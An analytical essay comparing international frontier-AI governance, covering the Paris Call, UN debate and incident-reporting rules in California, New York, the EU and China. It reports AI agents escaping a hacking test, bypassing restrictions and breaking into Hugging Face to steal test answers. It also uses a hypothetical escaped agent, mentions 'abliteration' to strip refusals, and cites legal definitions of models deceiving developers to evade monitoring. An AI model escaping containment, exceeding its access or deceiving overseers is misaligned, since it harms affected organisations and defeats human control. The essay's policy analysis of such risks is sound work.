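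Altman said companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He did not propose who should judge that evidence. The similar promise made in Seoul left that judgment to each company.

The verification Amodei requested would let governments check whether companies keep their promises. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be easier to agree on, since states have already outlawed the weapons. But the ban would add little unless governments also agreed on how to test whether a model could help someone make such weapons.

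Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies' warning to governments that the industry could not be left to prevent a disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global standards through the G20. The Trump administration disagreed. Michael Kratsios told the council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). The day before, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

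The government that Altman and Hassabis had wanted to lead a standards body was therefore unwilling to join a global one. China objected to a different part of the idea. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "clique" in technology that forced other countries to choose sides, a description that could fit a standards forum limited to democracies. Either country can veto a binding Security Council resolution. A narrower agreement, such as one on reporting incidents, would avoid some of these objections, and the two governments had already announced their own channel for incident reports.

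### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first lists of signatories named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. They also included ten companies and four civil society signatories, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's version, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the company Sakana AI.

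The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements and still being updated, which explains most of the difference. But the Dutch page gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine countries and does not explain the missing company. The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian version omits "verification" from the areas where participants agreed that results were urgent, while Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it. The commitments that follow do not set up any means of verification.

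The table goes through the main commitments in the Dutch version.

| Promise | Who makes it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Policymakers, researchers and developers | It will build on existing frameworks, and there is no deadline |
| Publish evaluation results in a standard format and create a shared public repository | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings, with no rule for deciding which are sensitive |
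| Comply strictly with safety standards, under official oversight and with independent evaluation | All signatories | The standards must be ones that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Policymakers | They only "recognize the need" for this |
| Disclose a model's abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | The text does not specify to whom or when |
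| Support evaluation by qualified outsiders | Developers | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
| Build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Only for operations within their control, with no rule for when to use them |
| Work on clear internal governance with independent oversight | Developers | They promise to work on it, not to achieve a particular result |
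| Share information and set up early warnings | Policymakers, researchers and developers | They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
| Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | Policymakers | Concerns must be about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds |

The declaration's promise of independent evaluation is much weaker in the developers' section than in the shared section. In the shared section, all signatories commit to independent evaluation as part of complying with official standards, without the words "where appropriate". In their own section, the developers promise to support such evaluation only where it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with what they already do. A company could cite the developers' section to refuse an evaluator. The shared commitment also has little effect in a country with no official safety standard for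 frontier models.

Developers made a firmer promise on shutdown mechanisms. The promise covers internal use, so it could apply to agents like those that escaped from tests in the summer, but it does not cover copies of an open model that other people run. The signatories acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but promised no specific action against it.

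The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments on whistleblowers and on publishing results in a comparable form. It does less to limit dangerous releases, because the companies promised to have a way to stop a model but, unlike in Seoul, set no condition that would require them to use it. The Call names the Seoul commitments as part of its foundation, so a signatory cannot easily claim that it replaces them.

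The Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties, which supports the French group CeSIA's complaint that it is weak. It also does not mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. On 24 September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), backed by CeSIA and one other organisation, had urged governments to limit this practice. AI Safety Connect signed the Paris Call anyway. People who want the same limits can reasonably disagree about whether a weak text is a useful first step or an excuse for delay.

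In the declaration, the signatories gave as reasons the global nature of the risks and the need for people to trust AI before they will adopt it widely. They also wanted a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and legal certainty for companies. Macron said AI posed real risks to "our collective security". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta, Stanciuc reported, although executives from both had attended the lunch in Évian.

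### Help with a shared problem, or influence over the rules?

The companies may have asked for common rules because such rules would let them slow down without losing ground to rivals or risking an antitrust case. Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio, who does not run a frontier developer, warned the same meeting that the dangers were "real and imminent", so the companies did not invent the concern to suit themselves.

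Some of these requests would also have downsides for the developers. Verification would subject their claims to outside checks, and accurate incident reporting would reveal failures that damage their reputations. Anthropic has asked Congress to let the US government block dangerous releases, a power that officials could use against Anthropic itself.

The other explanation is that the companies expected regulation and wanted to influence its contents. The common rules Amodei asked for, in place of splintered ones, would save every large developer money, whether or not they were strict. Lehane linked standards to continued access to models, and so to sales, days after Washington had cut off Anthropic's customers. Altman proposed a forum a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the companies already had a remedy to offer when that incident made governments more anxious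 to act. John Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict this advantage.

The companies' requests in Évian and New York also left out remedies their critics considered essential. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked governments to license AI systems before development and release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. The executives mostly asked for standards, testing and information sharing, which are easier for governments to agree on but leave developers with more control over what they build.

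The two motives are compatible, and the evidence supports both. The companies' public warnings are hard to explain as mere lobbying, because they invited lawsuits, protests and demands for a complete halt. But the details of the Paris Call fit the second motive better. The declaration lets developers continue with existing practices instead of requiring them to accept an outside evaluator. The published versions do not show whether companies or governments asked for that wording, though the drafting history might.

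The companies also did not act as a single group. Hassabis wanted an international standards body, but Google did not sign the Paris Call. Hugging Face signed it and wants much more openness than OpenAI or Anthropic offers. A developer would show most clearly that it mainly wants help with a shared danger by supporting a threshold that someone else sets and that would delay one of its own models.

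## Divergent national rules and the shared agenda

After a single accident, a developer that sells its models worldwide may have to deal with officials in California, New York, Brussels and China, who all apply different rules. Whether those rules still add up to a shared agenda depends on how much agreement a reader expects. Governments can agree in at least three ways:

- They can name the same risks, such as biological weapons.
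- They can use compatible tests and definitions, so that a test score or an "incident" means the same thing in each country.
- They can accept each other's results, so that a company need not repeat a test or a report for every regulator.

Frontier AI has no system through which governments accept each other's safety test results, and even the rules for reporting accidents differ widely between countries. The OECD has had such a system for chemicals since 1981. When a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical to an agreed standard, the other members accept the result, but each government still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

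### An escaped agent, from day 0

Suppose a large American developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On day 0 the model gets out of its test environment and gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and the developer finds out the same day. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice, and New York's law is in force, as it will be from 1 January 2027. The case resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

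| | Must anyone report? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Definition that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Arguably not | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Day 15 | "Critical safety incident" |
| New York | Arguably not | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Day 3 | The same as California's |
| EU code | Probably, if the AI Act covers the model | The developer, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Day 5 | "Serious cybersecurity breach" |
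| China | Only if the hacked organisation runs a network in China and the incident is serious enough | The hacked organisation, usually to the provincial cyberspace office | Day 0, within four hours | Harm to networks, systems or data that adversely affects the country, society or economy |

The state deadlines come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act. In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both legislatures define a critical safety incident in the same words, as any of four events:

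1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

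*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition, which Illinois also uses, to the Hugging Face break-in. The first three events require actual harm on a scale that the break-in did not cause, so only deception could apply. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and stole the answers to a test, but the public accounts do not show whether the agents tried to hide this. The exception for tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited and nobody was injured. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

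They also identify a deeper flaw, which is that a developer has to report an incident only if it decides the incident shows increased risk, although officials need the report to judge that risk. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the summaries don't cover incidents that the developer never assesses.

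The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is more likely to require a report, because a cyberattack can count even if nobody is hurt. A signatory has five days to report a breach after it learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the breach is enough. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights law. The signatory then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

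A developer could still contest the duty. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyber breaches, so the code may require more than the Act does. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

China's rules, in force since November 2025, cover cybersecurity incidents in general. Organisations that build or operate networks in China, or provide services through them, must report incidents at or above the second-lowest of four severity levels, according to the China Law Library's English translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than a million citizens' personal data, and notes that the rules also cover foreign companies that operate networks in China. Most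 operators have four hours to report. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour and must also tell the police (Mayer Brown, 2025).

Reports must include the likely attackers and any ransom demand, so the rules were apparently written for victims. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a company that had no network in China, the developer would probably not have to report it under these rules, apart from a general duty to tell the police about possible crimes. The American and European rules have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the developer to come forward. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

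A delay like that would widen the gap between the victim's reporting deadline and the developer's. Suppose the victim noticed the intrusion on day 0 but the developer connected it to its own agent only on day 5. A Chinese victim would still have to report on day 0. If the incident met each rule's definitions, the developer would have until day 8 in New York, day 10 under the EU code and day 20 in California.

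### Could one report serve everyone?

A single incident report could come close to meeting the content requirements of the EU code, California and New York. Under the EU code, a report should cover the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and its recommendations to officials. Reports to California and New York need only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could add the last two items to its European report in a few lines. If it filed everywhere by day 3, it would meet all the American and European deadlines.

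The Chinese and European forms both cover causes, harm and response, but different organisations fill them in. In China, a network operator that cannot yet explain the incident may send basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers similarly send a simple notice first, then a fuller report once they have dealt with the emergency.

Getting governments to accept each other's reports is a bigger obstacle than agreeing on what the reports should contain. California can let a developer follow a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York can do the same but requires a copy of each report. Neither law allows a state office to accept a report made to the other state or to the European Union, and Congress has not passed a general reporting law for frontier AI that either state could adopt.

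Officials could still share what they receive. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion. California's law mentions the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but no foreign authority. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU can exchange confidential information with other countries if they agree on how to protect it. The public will see only anonymised summaries from the states, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

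### The risk lists compared

The jurisdictions agree more about which dangers matter than about how to regulate them. In the table, "guidance" means China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025 and 2026.

| Risk | California and New York | EU code | China | Who names it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Named | Developers must always assess it | In guidance | All |
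| Cyberattacks | Named, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Developers must always assess it | In guidance | All |
| Loss of control | Named | Developers must always assess it | In guidance | All |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not named | Developers must always assess it | In guidance, as "cognitive warfare" | Some |
| Discrimination | Not named | Developers must consider it | In the assessment for public chatbots | Some |
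| AI that improves itself | Not named | A possible source of other risks | In guidance | Some |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Developers must consider it | Not a separate category in the rules for public chatbots | Few |
| Lawful military use by the state | Excluded in the case of the US government | Outside the AI Act | Outside the rules for public chatbots | None of the binding rules |

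China, the EU, California and New York all name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as risks, but they place different obligations on developers. Chinese developers can ignore China's guidance without penalty. Signatories of the EU code must assess all three risks for every covered model. California and New York require large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks and to follow their own policies.

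The American definition of catastrophic risk also sets a high threshold, since a single incident must involve more than 50 victims or over $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model in 100 separate frauds that cost $20 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. The EU code has no such figure, and its test is whether harm can spread at scale.

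None of these lists includes a capability threshold at which a developer must withhold a model. The shared agenda therefore covers only which subjects to address, and companies still set most of the thresholds.

### Signs of convergence

New York's law is the clearest case of deliberate alignment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that took much of its text from California but kept some of New York's provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. New York's law instead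 requires a report when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has happened.

Both states also built on the same company practice. Their legislatures wrote, in almost identical findings, that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but not all disclosed enough. Some agreement between governments may therefore come from the existing practices of the companies they regulate. The EU code's list has a wider origin, since its drafting took international approaches into account.

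Chinese documents increasingly address the same topics as Western ones. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the earlier principle on preventing loss of control and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can predict and control. TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Chinese officials are also preparing a mandatory national standard for agents, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026).

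Definitions of an AI accident are converging outside the frontier laws. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) cited the OECD, which defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, written by a mostly Chinese group, adopted a very similar definition. "Development" can include testing, so an agent that escaped during a test would count if it caused any of these harms. The definitions don't require deception or 50 victims, but they also don't cover near misses.

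Some people in China are also interested in accepting foreign test results. In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a Chinese standards group, proposed exploring mutual international recognition of evaluations, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

### Signs of divergence

Zhou's proposal would be hard to carry out while China remains outside the international network of testing institutes. The United States is also building its own group of partners, Pax Silica, while China is building another, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A shared definition does not help much if officials in one group distrust tests from the other.

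Priorities within China differ too. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance. It also reports that the emergency guidelines of September 2025 mention frontier risks only briefly, and that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal duties. A September 2026 headline in the same publication describes the regulator as flagging loss of control and biological risks, so the regulator's position may be changing.

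Many countries have little to harmonise. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it studied had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In practice, the rest can either copy an existing system or wait for an international one.

### Many forums and no hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a "regime complex". In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor described it as a set of narrower, linked institutions with no overall hierarchy. They argued that governments with different interests, facing great uncertainty, were unlikely to build one comprehensive system, and that a looser set could be more flexible across issues and adapt better over time. They proposed judging each complex by criteria such as coherence, accountability and fairness, since they did not assume that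 every one works well.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs had made the opposing argument in 2007, that fragmentation serves powerful states, which can pick the forum that suits them or create a new one. Weaker states find it harder to form coalitions across many small negotiations, and nobody is clearly responsible when the results conflict.

Events in frontier AI support both views. Within four months of the Hugging Face break-in, the United States and China had announced a channel for incidents, and six countries had signed a call in Paris for early warnings. Neither step required a global treaty. But the United States rejected a global structure at the UN while negotiating directly with China, an option few countries have. Companies can also choose among forums, as Google did when it stayed out of the Paris Call.

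### Do strict rules spread, or light ones?

In a 2012 article and a later book, the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules through markets the "Brussels effect". She sets five conditions for it. The market must be large, its officials must be able to enforce rules, and they must choose strict ones. The rules must also target something that companies cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. Following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for a company than making different products for different markets. Companies that follow the strict rule worldwide may then ask their own governments to impose it on local rivals.

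Safety testing partly meets the last condition. The EU code requires reproducible tests and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of them. A developer that has run such tests has little reason to run weaker ones for American customers. The code also does not require outside evaluators to be European, so one evaluation could support a company's safety claims in both the EU and the United States.

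Critics doubt that the effect will extend to the whole AI Act, because companies can separate many products and documents by market. A developer can send its full safety report to the AI Office and publish much less elsewhere. It can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with a new model in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A US government order about foreign users had a larger effect on a single product, leading Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

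Chinese standards could spread by a different route. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that they would have global effects because China develops so much AI. This is especially plausible for open models, since anyone who downloads one also gets whatever safeguards its developer built in.

The opposite worry is that companies will choose the jurisdiction with the lightest rules. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom in American company law to attract businesses. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for companies in states with bad laws, so competition between states could improve the rules. Winter's argument is weaker for catastrophic AI risks, because most of the people who would suffer are neither investors nor customers.

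Moving its headquarters would do little to help a company escape the newest laws. New York's act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, and the EU's act applies to models sold in the EU. A company could move a risky test more easily than it could move its customers, so gaps in the rules on testing are important.

Light rules can also spread without any company relocating, as when New York weakened its act to bring it close to California's. Harmonised rules are therefore not necessarily strong.

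### Common rules or several experiments

Supporters of harmonisation can cite the escaped agent, because different definitions and deadlines take up a developer's time during an emergency and no official receives a full account. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law "another unique state standard" and notes its tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal approach. However, the extra deadline is a modest burden for companies with revenue above $500 million.

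A better reason to harmonise national rules is to make their results comparable. If one regulator counts only incidents with deaths and another counts every serious breach, readers cannot tell from the totals which country's rules work better. The World Internet Conference similarly wants governments to coordinate evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence.

The argument for letting jurisdictions experiment with different rules is that little is known about which safeguards work. The state laws support this argument, because three legislatures used the same definition of an incident and so created the same gap. The EU code took a different approach and would probably have covered the case if the Act applied. Rost considers redundancy and institutional diversity necessary for a system to survive failures. With a single worldwide definition, one drafting mistake could have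 left every regulator without a report.

Rost's own example of decentralised rules also shows the limits of this argument. American states decide separately on software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, so one bad tool cannot harm the whole country. But nobody monitors the tools across states, and the states have no standard way to report errors and do not share performance data. They therefore learn much less from their experiments than they could.

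A state that experiments with weak rules on dangerous frontier AI models could expose people anywhere to harm from an escaped agent or an AI-assisted pandemic. Such an experiment differs from those the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis had in mind in 1932, when he praised the freedom of a state to try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

The evidence favours comparable test methods and a common minimum for reporting, while leaving governments free to set stricter rules and try different audits, penalties and limits on release. The chemical system works much like this. The reporting minimum would have to cover agents that enter outside systems during tests, regardless of the damage, and officials would need the power to update it as they learn which incidents matter.

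California cannot easily make that change through its existing review process. Every year, starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. That review does not cover the definition of an incident, so legislators would have to change it themselves. New York's new office has a broader task, since its yearly reports must include any changes it recommends to the act, but the first report is not due until 2028.
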